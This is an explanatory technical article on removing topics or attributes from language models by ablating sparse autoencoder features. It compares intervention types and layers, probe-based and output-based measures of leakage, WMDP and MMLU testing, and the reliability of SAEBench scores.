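# How the choice of intervention and layer affects leakage after removing sparse autoencoder features

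## Sparse autoencoder features, their removal and leakage

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as viruses or the gender of the person a text describes. This suggests a way to remove a topic or attribute from a model by finding the features that represent it and switching them off while the model runs. Leakage is whatever remains of the topic or attribute after the removal. The amount of leakage depends on the value each feature is set to, when the edit is applied, and which layer or layers it acts on.

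The approach is appealing because a person can inspect it. Fine-tuning can stop a model from answering questions about pathogens, but it gives little insight into what changed inside the model. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used SAEs because they hoped to be more confident that the knowledge was gone and not just kept out of the model's answers.

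### The residual stream and the SAE

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back to the vector. The symbol h denotes the residual stream at one position after one layer. Later layers receive the results of earlier layers only through vectors like h, so changing h changes the input to later layers.

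The individual coordinates of h mean little on their own because a model represents more concepts than h has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. SAEs are meant to separate the concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that SAEs trained only on unlabelled activations produced features that were easier to interpret than those of comparable methods. It also lists targeted model editing as a possible use.

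An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes an activation for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, aᵢ is a number that sets how easily the feature fires, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. (Some SAEs use a different cut-off, such as keeping only the 32 largest activations.) The decoder then rebuilds h by multiplying each feature's decoder direction dᵢ by fᵢ and adding up the results. The SAE is trained to make the rebuilt vector close to h, with a penalty for using many features at once. One SAE used by Farrell and colleagues has about 16,000 features, of which around 59 are active on an average token.

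The rebuilt vector never matches h perfectly, and Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, write the full relation with a term for the difference. In the notation used here it is

h = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b + ε

where b is a constant vector and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the features do not account for. The equation is exact, but only because ε takes up whatever the features miss. An edit replaces some activations fᵢ with new values fᵢ′ and leaves the rest alone, including ε:

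h′ = h + Σᵢ (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ

Editing feature activations therefore cannot change any part of the target that is in ε, however well the researcher chooses the features.

### Why a feature has two vectors

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes fᵢ as a measure of how much the model uses a feature on a given input, and dᵢ as what the feature writes into the residual stream. The encoder vector eᵢ is used to detect the feature, and the best vector for detecting a feature generally differs from the one that describes its contribution.

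A feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ because features interfere with each other. Suppose two features have decoder directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1, with d₁ · d₂ = 0.5, and h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂. Measuring the first feature with its own decoder direction gives d₁ · h = f₁ + 0.5f₂, so the first feature seems active whenever the second one is. The vector e₁ = (d₁ − 0.5d₂)/0.75, which points 30 degrees away from d₁, avoids this interference because e₁ · h = f₁ exactly. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* likewise argues that the decoder is probably closer to the "true" direction of the feature, while the encoder has to allow for interference from other features.

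A feature's encoder and decoder vectors differ more in some models than in others. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked which features line up with a coherent group of words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder vectors did so mostly in the early layers and hardly at all after the first third of the model. The share of decoder vectors that did so rose from near zero to more than half by the last layer. In the Gemma 2 models, which supply most of the evidence on removal, a feature's two vectors are closely aligned and show much the same pattern.

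A feature's encoder and decoder can also fail separately. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn a correct decoder direction while the matching encoder entry almost never fires, because competing features activate instead. Removing that feature because its decoder direction looked right would have almost no effect. More generally, the encoder determines at which tokens an edit to a feature's activation takes effect, and the decoder direction determines what the edit removes or adds.

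### Editing features while the model runs

Researchers first have to find the features to remove. For a topic, they usually compare a forget set, which is text on that topic, with a retain set, which is text on which the model should behave as before. Farrell and colleagues count how often each feature fires in each set. They discard features that fire too often on the retain set (for example, on more than 1% of tokens), rank the rest by how often they fire on the forget set, and take the top 10, 20 or 50. For an attribute like gender, a person can also read through the candidate features and judge each one.

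The model then processes text as usual up to the chosen layer. There the SAE computes the activations, the edit changes h into h′, and the later layers continue from h′. Four edits cover most of the literature:

- Zero-ablation sets the feature's activation to zero, which subtracts fᵢdᵢ from h.
- Mean-ablation sets it to its average over a stated set of texts.
- Negative clamping sets it to a fixed negative number −c, usually only on tokens where the feature was active.
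- Projection deletes everything in h that lies along dᵢ, or along several such directions.

Unlike the other interventions, projection does not use the encoder. It applies whether or not the feature is active, and it also removes whatever other features, b and ε contribute along the same direction.

Besides choosing the edit itself, a researcher has to choose which layer or layers to edit. Each layer needs its own SAE, with its own dictionary, so moving the edit means finding the features again. Farrell and colleagues worked at layer 9 of 18 in one model and at layer 3 in another. An early edit leaves many later layers that can respond to the change, while a late edit comes after much of the model has already used the target.

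### Two senses of leakage

In one sense of leakage, information about the target can still be read from the activations after the edit. The standard example is a classifier that infers a person's profession from a text and relies on gender to do it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a person inspected the 67 features behind such a classifier and switched off those irrelevant to profession. The classifier then almost stopped depending on gender, but gender could still be readable from the edited activations. One can test this by training a probe, meaning a simple classifier, to predict gender from them. If the probe's accuracy is well above chance, gender has leaked.

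In the other sense, knowledge has leaked if it still shows in the model's outputs. One biosecurity test question is about what to infer from captive bats harbouring less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The correct option is that human activity exerts selective pressure. If a model with its biology features switched off still picks that option by using retained knowledge, and not by guessing, the knowledge has leaked regardless of what a probe finds inside the model.

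After an edit, a probe may still read a fact that the model can no longer use, or miss one that the model still uses. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which an activation holds the same yes-or-no fact y twice, h = (y, y), and the edit deletes the first coordinate. If the later layers use the first coordinate, the model fails at its task, but a refitted probe, trained afresh after the edit, reads y from the second coordinate without loss. If the later layers use the second coordinate, the model works as before, but an old probe that relied on the first finds nothing.

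The easier mismatch to produce in a real model is one where the information stays in the model but no longer appears in its outputs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, note that intervening on a few important features can change a model's behavior even when the concept is spread over many others. Some of those others may be near-copies. Zhang and Wang found pairs of distinct features with almost the same decoder direction, and the features that contribute most to the activations were more redundant than the rest. The weights also hold the information, and editing activations does not change them. Farrell and colleagues say that their method changes the output but leaves the original knowledge in place.

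The opposite mismatch, where a probe fails to detect a fact but the model still produces it, can arise because a probe tests only one location with one method. Most probes are linear, but transformer layers are not, so a later layer may be able to use a trace that the probe cannot detect. Later layers also have their own weights and may supply a fact that was never present at the edited layer. A failed probe at layer 3 is therefore weak evidence about the model's final output.

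### The usual tests and the usual rival

Most measurements of leakage in the outputs use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, assembled 3,668 four-choice questions from experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The biosecurity part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions on subjects such as virology, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. The questions avoid the most dangerous knowledge and test knowledge close to it, so that publishing them does little harm. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 25%.

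MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a test in the same multiple-choice format that covers a wide range of academic subjects. Researchers use it to check for side effects, since a good removal lowers the WMDP-Bio score without changing the MMLU score. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 14,042 MMLU questions. Farrell and colleagues used only 97 for one model and 300 for the other, from four subjects. With 97 questions, a single changed answer moves the score by about a percentage point.

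Scores from different papers are often not comparable, because many SAE studies exclude questions that the model might have guessed, keeping only those that the unedited model answers correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. For gemma-2b-it, which answers 44% of WMDP-Bio correctly, this left Farrell and colleagues with 172 questions. Muhamed and colleagues kept 522 for gemma-2-2b-it. A score of 50% on the full test would be respectable for an unedited model of this size. On the filtered subset, the unedited model scores 100% by construction, so 50% after an edit means that the model now fails half the questions it had reliably answered correctly.

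The method that SAE edits have to beat is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with the benchmark. RMU fine-tunes the weights of three neighbouring layers to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖h_new − c·u‖² on the forget set + α‖h_new − h_old‖² on the retain set

Here h_old and h_new are the activations before and after fine-tuning, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push activations along u, and α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The first part pushes activations on hazardous text towards a large meaningless vector, which later layers process poorly. The second keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. For biosecurity, the forget set consists of the PubMed papers from which the experts generated questions, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. SAE studies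 have mostly used the same two datasets.

On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The MMLU average hides some damage to related knowledge, since the model also lost much of its introductory virology. Li and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations at every layer, using half of the questions, and the probes did only slightly better than chance on the other half. RMU probably did not remove the knowledge cleanly, although it looks close to doing so by both senses of leakage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, and Farrell and colleagues cite later work by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered a significant fraction of the knowledge by projecting a single direction out of the activations. It is therefore uncertain whether RMU erased anything, but Farrell and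 colleagues found that their own SAE edits had similar or larger side effects.

Nearly all the evidence on SAE edits comes from small models, mostly Google's Gemma models of about 2 billion parameters. Farrell and colleagues used gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, Muhamed and colleagues used gemma-2-2b-it, and Karvonen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B. Researchers use these models because they contain enough biology knowledge to test its removal, experiments on them run quickly, and ready-made SAEs exist for Gemma 2. Newer work has not used larger models. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Whether the best layer or the right number of features carries over to models many times larger is mostly a guess.

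## How to test what an intervention has left behind and what it has damaged

Which intervention looks less damaging can depend on the test. When Farrell and colleagues compared their SAE edits with RMU on gemma-2-2b-it at similar WMDP-Bio scores, RMU did less harm to the model's answers on unrelated multiple-choice questions, but the SAE edits seemed to do less harm to its predictions of ordinary web text. Tests of leakage have the same problem, because two probes can give opposite results for the same edit.

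### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher can use a frozen or a refitted probe to test whether an edit removed gender from the activations. A frozen probe is trained before the edit and applied unchanged to the edited activations, while a refitted probe is trained again on the edited activations.

Frozen and refitted probes can disagree completely. In the earlier example of h = (y, y), where the edit deletes the first coordinate, a frozen probe that relied on that coordinate performs at chance, while a refitted probe recovers y from the second.

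A frozen probe is bound to fail after a researcher projects its own direction w out of the activation h. For any w of length 1, projection computes h′ = h − (w · h)w, so w · h′ = w · h − w · h = 0 regardless of what else the activation contains. Finding the frozen probe at chance is therefore no evidence that the information has gone.

For SAE features the link is looser. Setting a group of features to zero changes a frozen probe's score by −Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ), so the effect depends on how closely the decoder directions dᵢ line up with the probe's weights w. Whatever new values the researcher chooses, the edit can only change h within the span of the edited features' decoder directions. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, editing 20 features leaves a subspace of at least 748 dimensions unchanged, and a refitted probe can use all of it.

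Frozen probes are still the right way to find out which features a particular classifier relies on. For example, *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a probe that recognises actions in videos from SAE features. Zeroing the 50 features with the largest probe weights lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while zeroing 50 random features made almost no difference. The probe evidently used those 50 features, but only refitting it could show whether the other features held the same information.

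A frozen probe is also a poor guide to what the model will do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judge factual statements as true or false under an instruction to deceive. They ranked SAE features once by how well each decoder direction lined up with a probe for truth, and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Zero-ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for random features. Yet the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones, so choosing features by their effect on the frozen probe would have selected those with less effect on the output.

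### What refitting finds after a removal

Jiang ran the refitting test on models that had each learned one exactly defined task. In Parity, the model tracks whether a string of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. In Dyck-2, it tracks how deeply two kinds of bracket are nested, and in a third task it tracks the combined effect of a series of permutations. The models were small four-layer networks of five types, including transformers and Mamba, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention. Jiang also fine-tuned three pretrained models, Mamba-130M and the transformers Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Pythia-410M learned only Dyck-2.

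Deleting the probe's direction hardly ever made the target less readable. In the four-layer transformer trained on Dyck-2, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. In the four-layer Mamba trained on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 runs on the small networks, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. When the target had several classes, so the probe used several directions, deleting all of them did not make the target less readable either.

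A more thorough method is iterative nullspace projection, which earlier researchers devised for removing attributes like gender from text representations. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the target.
2. Project the probe's direction out of the activations.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and continue until no linear probe beats chance.

The deleted directions together span a subspace, and a researcher can then delete that subspace while the model runs and measure how much worse it does. In Jiang's small networks, the process used between 66 and 100 of the 128 dimensions on average, and many runs hit a cap of 100 with the target still partly readable. Deleting that many dimensions can hurt a model whatever they contain, so Jiang also deleted random subspaces of the same size. The measure of harm is the relative loss of accuracy:

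relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A value of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing. On Parity, deleting the probe subspace produced a value of 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, while deleting random subspaces produced values under 0.03. Deleting a single probe direction had lowered Pythia's performance by at most 3.6 percentage points on average at any layer. Pythia needed the information for most of its performance, but a researcher who had deleted only a single direction would have concluded that the model made little use of it.

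The two large losses are rough figures. Jiang allowed up to 256 deleted directions out of 768 in these two models, and only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within that limit. Complete removal might have cost more. The result for Pythia also varied widely across its four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35. On Dyck-2, random subspaces of the same size cost Pythia-160M 0.42, so much of the loss there came from deleting a third of the layer. (The layer at which a probe read the target best was also not the one where deleting its direction did most harm, which complicates the choice of layer.)

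Jiang worked with probe directions rather than SAEs, but the result still gives a reason to expect leakage from SAE edits. Deleting a direction fitted to the target left the target readable, so deleting a few decoder directions that weren't fitted to it probably will too. For each target, researchers have to measure how much remains after editing 50 well-chosen features, which takes only one more probe fit.

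This test is valid only if the probe and the edit act on the same vector. With Pythia models, a standard software option returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation step, while an edit normally changes the vector before that step. A probe fitted to the returned activations therefore tests a different vector from the one the researcher edited, and the output contains no sign of the mistake.

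### When linear probes find nothing

Information can remain even when a refitted probe scores at chance, because most probes can only detect linear patterns. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports on networks in which further training had suppressed a feature until linear probes were near chance. A more flexible classifier, built from many decision trees, still detected the feature. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was about 0.72, compared with 0.93 before the suppression and 0.5 for guessing. But the remaining trace was fragile. Adding a small amount of random noise to the activations reduced the tree classifier to chance too, although the same noise had barely affected it before the suppression.

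Whether such a trace matters depends on whether later layers can use it. One of Jiang's runs suggests that they may be able to use information that linear probes can't find. In a four-layer Mamba trained on Parity, removing just 23 directions with iterative nullspace projection brought a fresh linear probe at that layer down to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, yet the model still solved the task as well as before. This was the only run of its kind among the small networks.

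Trying several kinds of probe helps, but no list of probes is complete. Jiang cites earlier work in which researchers removed an attribute so that one nonlinear classifier could not recover it, but another still could. A sensible report therefore names the probes that failed to recover the information and claims only that those probes failed.

### Two SAEBench scores for removal

SAEBench includes two scores that look like ready-made tests of leakage. The first is spurious correlation removal (SCR). Karvonen and colleagues take short biographies and train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then find the SAE features that contribute most to a separate gender probe, set them to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

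SCR = (A_edited − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where A_biased is the classifier's accuracy before the edit, A_edited is its accuracy after, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the wanted distinction. If the three are 65%, 80% and 95%, the edit has closed half the gap and SCR is 0.5.

The second score, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), uses several classes, such as five professions, with one probe for each. Karvonen and colleagues zero the features most relevant to one class and record how far the accuracy of every probe falls:

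TPP = average fall for the targeted class − average fall for the other classes

Their printed formula subtracts the accuracies in the opposite order, but they describe a high score as good, which fits the order used here. Both scores come from a sweep from 5 to 500 zeroed features, and the main results use 20.

Neither score involves refitting the probe. In both formulas, the edited classifier is the original with some features zeroed, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes SCR as removing a bias from a probe "without retraining". An SCR of 1 would therefore mean that this classifier had stopped relying on gender, but a new classifier might still read gender from the same activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that zeroing features is a strict test, because a concept loses all its influence only if the researcher has found every feature that represents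 it. That is true of the concept's influence on the whole model, but a frozen classifier can lose its bias much sooner, once the features it uses are gone.

A low SCR score is also ambiguous. It can mean that the edit left gender in place, or that it removed gender but also damaged the profession signal, so that A_edited hardly rose. TPP has a similar problem. An edit that lowers the targeted probe's accuracy by 30 points and the others' by 10 gets the same score as one that lowers the targeted probe's by 20 and leaves the others unchanged. Anyone using these scores to study leakage would need to report their components separately.

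### How reliable the two scores are

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, checked its scores in three ways and recommends against using SCR and TPP at all.

The first check ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. TPP with 10 zeroed features averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so much of any single result was noise. SCR was steadier, averaging 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008. Even so, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.03 for a single run of each to tell them apart.

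Chanin then tracked four SAEs through training, during which a good metric should rise. With 500 features zeroed, both SCR and TPP fell. With 10 zeroed, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

The last check compared SCR and TPP scores with how well each SAE had recovered the true directions, which could be measured because the artificial activations were built from 16,384 known features. SCR's rank correlation with recovery was +0.65 with 10 zeroed features but −0.64 with 500, so at 500 the SAEs that recovered the directions better tended to score worse. Even with 10 zeroed features, a perfect SAE that Chanin constructed from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP was uncorrelated with recovery at 10 features and moderately correlated (+0.60) at 500.

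The scores are noisy, but they do reflect real properties of an SAE. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions so that each feature wrote the wrong vector, SCR fell from 0.21 to zero, while the result of a common test that only trains probes on feature activations did not change. Chanin's audit is about ranking SAEs, which is somewhat different from comparing two interventions on one SAE, but the noise and the choice of score affect both. For example, *ReSAE* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with a variant designed for edits at several layers and finds that the variant is better on TPP at most settings but usually worse on SCR.

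### Multiple-choice questions in 24 orderings

Tests of the model's outputs avoid these problems with probes, but they have to separate knowledge from guessing. Farrell and colleagues therefore keep only the questions that the unedited model answers correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. A model that always chose option A would be right only in the 6 orderings that put the correct option first. With one ordering per question, it would get about a quarter of the questions right, which could be mistaken for knowledge.

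A model's preference for one letter can distort its multiple-choice score. Farrell and colleagues found that gemma-2b-it answered A on 25% of questions before RMU and on 62% after it. If a researcher tested such a model with the answer options in only one order, its score would depend partly on how often the correct answer was A.

By the same arithmetic, Farrell and colleagues hold that a perfectly unlearned model should get at most 6 of the 24 orderings right. Random guessing gets 6 right on average, and a model that consistently chooses the same wrong answer gets none. The limit works better as an average over many questions than as a test of a single question, because a model that guessed independently on each ordering would exceed 6 on about 39% of questions.

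Checking all the orderings can change the result considerably. On the question about antibiotic resistance in bats, one of Farrell and colleagues' edits made the model answer incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orderings, which just met the target. For other combinations of feature and question, the number of failed orderings ranged from 2 to 24. When only 2 failed, a test that used just one of those 2 orderings would have counted the knowledge as removed, even though the model answered correctly in the other 22.

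Scores well below chance need a different interpretation. A model that has lost the relevant knowledge should get about 25% of answers right over many questions. If it gets only 5% right, something in the edited model is steering it away from the correct options, which requires information about which options are correct. The edit itself can supply that information. In the bat question, the edited feature fired mainly on the text of the correct answer, so an edit that acts wherever the feature fires can single out that option. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying knowledge, which should lead to guessing, and replacing it with a consistent wrong answer. They leave open which is preferable, but guessing is more reassuring for someone worried about leakage.

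For gemma-2b-it, the filter discards more than 86% of WMDP-Bio and keeps the questions that the model answers most reliably. If an edit removed those answers but left weaker knowledge in place, such as facts that the model gets right in 18 of 24 orderings, the filtered score would not show what remained.

### Producing, understanding and restoring

A model can also lose one use of its knowledge and keep the others. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French, but the model still understood French and its MMLU performance was intact. Testing only whether the model could write in French would have made the removal look complete.

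The finding concerns a language, which a model can understand without writing it. Understanding and production may not separate as neatly for a fact about virology, but the same kind of test can be used. A model that no longer names a pathogen when asked directly might still recognise a correct description of it, translate a passage about it, or use the fact as a step in a longer answer. Multiple-choice questions test recognition and free-text questions test production. Most of the evidence on SAE edits comes from multiple choice. Farrell and colleagues tried some free-text prompts based on the same facts, but only as case studies.

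Another approach is to try to bring the knowledge back. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, did this with image classifiers to which they had applied 12 unlearning methods. They used an SAE to find the features specific to the forgotten class, and moved those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original:

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

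Most methods failed the test. One method, which trains the model on random labels, had cut accuracy on pictures of birds to 0%, but restoring the features at any of three layers raised it to 100%. With a method that resets some of the layers, accuracy stayed at 0% after the features were restored.

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class, but their test partly puts back the information it is meant to detect. The restored values come from the original model, which can still recognise birds, and the formula amplifies the difference tenfold. High accuracy afterwards shows that the later layers can still use bird features when they receive them, but it is weaker evidence that the unlearned model had kept those features itself. Even a model that started from general pretraining and was retrained without any bird pictures recovered to over 95%. For SAE edits that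 leave the weights alone, a restoration test adds nothing, since switching off the edit restores everything.

### Measuring damage

An edit that made the model output nonsense would pass every output test above, so leakage results should include a measure of damage. The most common measure is accuracy on MMLU. Farrell and colleagues, and later Karvonen and colleagues, use four of its subjects: US history, geography, computer science and human aging. Accuracy on these subjects shows whether the edit has broken the model's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but not whether it has damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, where an edit to biology features is most likely to do harm.

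The second measure is added loss on ordinary text. A language model's loss is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Farrell and colleagues compute

added loss = loss of the edited model − loss of the original model

over 50,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. This covers far more kinds of text than four school subjects do, but it averages away damage that is severe and rare. If a biology feature fires on one token in a thousand and the edit adds a loss of 1 at each of those tokens and nowhere else, the average rises by only 0.001. Edits that act only where a feature fires therefore have an advantage on this measure, which may be part of the reason that SAE edits did better than RMU on added loss and worse on MMLU.

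The third is fluency, meaning whether the model still writes well-formed text. Tiwari and colleagues use a simple check for their true-or-false task, interpreting an effect only if the model keeps answering with one of the two allowed words, which it always did in their experiments. A model that answered "false" to everything would also pass, so they add other checks. They measure how far the edit shifts the model's next-token probabilities, how much of the activation it removes (5.7% of its length for the most effective group of features), and the effect of removing the same number of random features. The random comparison is the most informative of these for leakage because it separates the loss of the target from the general effect of disturbing the model.

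### Comparing interventions at equal damage

Nearly every intervention has a strength that the researcher can turn up, such as the number of features or the size of a negative value. More strength usually lowers the WMDP-Bio score and does more damage, so comparing two interventions at arbitrary strengths mostly shows which one the researcher turned up further. The following invented figures, on filtered questions where the unedited model scores 100%, show how this can mislead:

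| Strength | A: WMDP-Bio | A: MMLU | B: WMDP-Bio | B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 99.5% | 55% | 99.3% |
| Medium | 45% | 97% | 48% | 98.5% |
| Strong | 30% | 93% | 42% | 97% |

If each intervention is represented by its lowest WMDP-Bio score, A scores lower than B, 30% to 42%. If MMLU has to stay above 99%, only the weak settings qualify, and B scores lower, 55% to A's 70%. B also scores lower if the limit is 97%, 42% to A's 45%. A's lead in the first comparison came entirely from a setting that did more damage than any of B's.

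SAEBench builds this comparison into its unlearning score. Karvonen and colleagues run each SAE at 16 settings, combining two limits on how often a feature may fire on the retain set, two numbers of features and four negative values. They discard every setting that leaves MMLU accuracy at 0.99 or below and report the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among the rest. The MMLU questions have been through the same filter, so the unedited model starts at 1.00 and a setting is kept only if it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

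That limit is coarse with so few questions. On the 300 MMLU questions that Farrell and colleagues kept for gemma-2-2b-it, an edited model could get 2 wrong and pass, but a third error would disqualify it. On the 97 they kept for gemma-2b-it, a single error would be too many. Taking the best of 16 settings also favours settings that scored well by chance on these questions. A researcher can correct for this by choosing the setting on one half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half.

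Using a single damage limit also doesn't show how interventions compare at other levels of damage. Farrell and colleagues plot WMDP-Bio accuracy against damage for every setting, measuring damage by added loss in one plot and by MMLU in another. For the same amount of removal, editing 10 features added less loss than editing 20 or 50, but the number of features made no clear difference in the MMLU plot.

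## Setting a feature to zero or to its mean

The simplest way to remove a feature is to replace its activation fᵢ with a constant v at every token. With only one feature edited, the formula for h′ becomes

h′ = h + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

Zero-ablation uses v = 0, and mean-ablation uses v = f̄, the feature's average activation over some reference texts.

The activations after zero-ablation and after mean-ablation differ only by f̄dᵢ, which is the same vector at every token. A linear probe can cancel a constant vector by changing its intercept, so a linear probe refitted at the edited layer can recover the same information after either edit. The choice between zero and the mean can still change the model's outputs, because the later layers stay fixed.

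### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

The formula keeps the reconstruction error ε, as Tiwari and colleagues do when they edit their models. The alternative is to give the later layers only the edited reconstruction, Σⱼ fⱼ′dⱼ + b. That removes any part of the target in ε, but also everything else the SAE missed.

Farrell and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Gemma-2-2B with the SAE's reconstruction, without editing any features. Over 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the loss rose by 0.8631 for the base model and 0.8860 for the chat model. These are large increases, equivalent to dividing the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct next token by about 2.4.

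*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives smaller figures for layer 12 of the same model. For a common type of SAE with about 20 active features per token, the added loss fell from 0.579 nats with a dictionary of 4,096 features to 0.450 with 16,384 and 0.378 with 65,536. Another type, with the largest dictionary and about 80 active features per token, added about 0.25 nats. Even that is large compared with the effect of removing a feature. When *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) zeroed 50 top-ranked features of Gemma-2-2B one at a time, the average effect was 0.0159 nats per prediction.

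A researcher who zeroes one feature and also drops the reconstruction error is therefore mostly measuring the effect of dropping the error. Researchers who drop the error should compare the edited model with the same model running on the unedited reconstruction, not with the original model.

Leakage through the error may also depend on text length. SAEs reconstruct the early tokens of a text better than the later ones, so *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) leaves out the first 200 tokens of each text. A typical multiple-choice question is shorter than that, so tests like WMDP-Bio may understate how much would leak through the error in a long document.

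### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two dimensions, b is zero, and the SAE has two features with overlapping directions:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), f₁ = 3, f₂ = 2, ε = (0.5, 0)

Then h = 3d₁ + 2d₂ + ε = (4.7, 1.6). Feature 1 represents the target. Setting feature 1 to zero gives (1.7, 1.6), which still has 1.7 along d₁, 1.2 from feature 2 and 0.5 from the error. Setting feature 1 to a mean of 0.4 leaves 2.1 along d₁. Setting feature 1 to zero and dropping the error leaves 1.2.

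With ε₁ for the error's first coordinate, the amount left along d₁ is

v + 0.6f₂ + ε₁

Setting v = −1.7 would bring this to zero at the token above, but f₂ and ε₁ change from token to token. At an off-topic token with f₁ = f₂ = 0 and ε₁ = −0.1, the same constant would leave −1.8. A constant shifts every token by the same amount, so the variation in f₂ and ε₁ remains, and a probe can use it.

The amounts along d₁ at these two tokens show what each edit does:

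| Edit to feature 1 | On-topic token | Off-topic token | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | −0.1 | 4.8 |
| Zero at every token | 1.7 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Mean (0.4) at every token | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Mean (0.4) only where active | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |

Setting a feature to zero at every token leaves the same gap as setting it to its mean at every token. Setting it to the mean only where it was active leaves a larger gap, because the feature is then 0.4 wherever it fired and 0 elsewhere. This edit removes information about how strongly the feature fired but not about where it fired.

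Whether the remaining 1.7 counts as leakage depends on whether feature 2 and the error correlate with the target. If feature 2 fires equally often on every topic, its 1.2 gives a probe no information about the target. If it fires mostly on the target topic, a probe can use that 1.2 and the 1.6 in the second coordinate, which no edit to feature 1 can change. A probe can also use the error if it correlates with the target.

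### Split, absorbed and hedged features

In a real SAE, other features often carry part of the target concept. One reason is feature splitting, where the SAE represents a concept with several narrower features. Zeroing one leaves the others in place, but a researcher who finds them all can zero them together.

Absorption is harder to notice. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature for US cities that fires on most of them but not on New York or Detroit, where a feature for the specific city fires instead. The Detroit feature's decoder direction then includes the general concept of a US city as well as Detroit itself. On a text about Detroit, the general feature is already at zero, so zero-ablating it does nothing, and the Detroit feature still adds "US city" to the residual stream. Mean-ablation would be slightly worse, because it would also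 add some of the general feature's direction.

Absorption happens because the training penalty favours using few features at once, and one feature that covers both Detroit and "US city" incurs a smaller penalty than two. It gets worse in wider SAEs because they have room for more specific features.

Chanin and colleagues identify a problem called hedging in SAEs that are too narrow to give every concept its own feature. If two concepts are correlated and only one has a feature, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the other concept into that feature. In an artificial example with one feature and two concepts, where the second concept occurred only with the first, the feature's direction included the second concept at about a quarter of the strength of the first. Zeroing such a feature removes some of both concepts, so it can damage one that the researcher wanted to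 keep. Parts of the target concept may also remain in features that the researcher did not zero.

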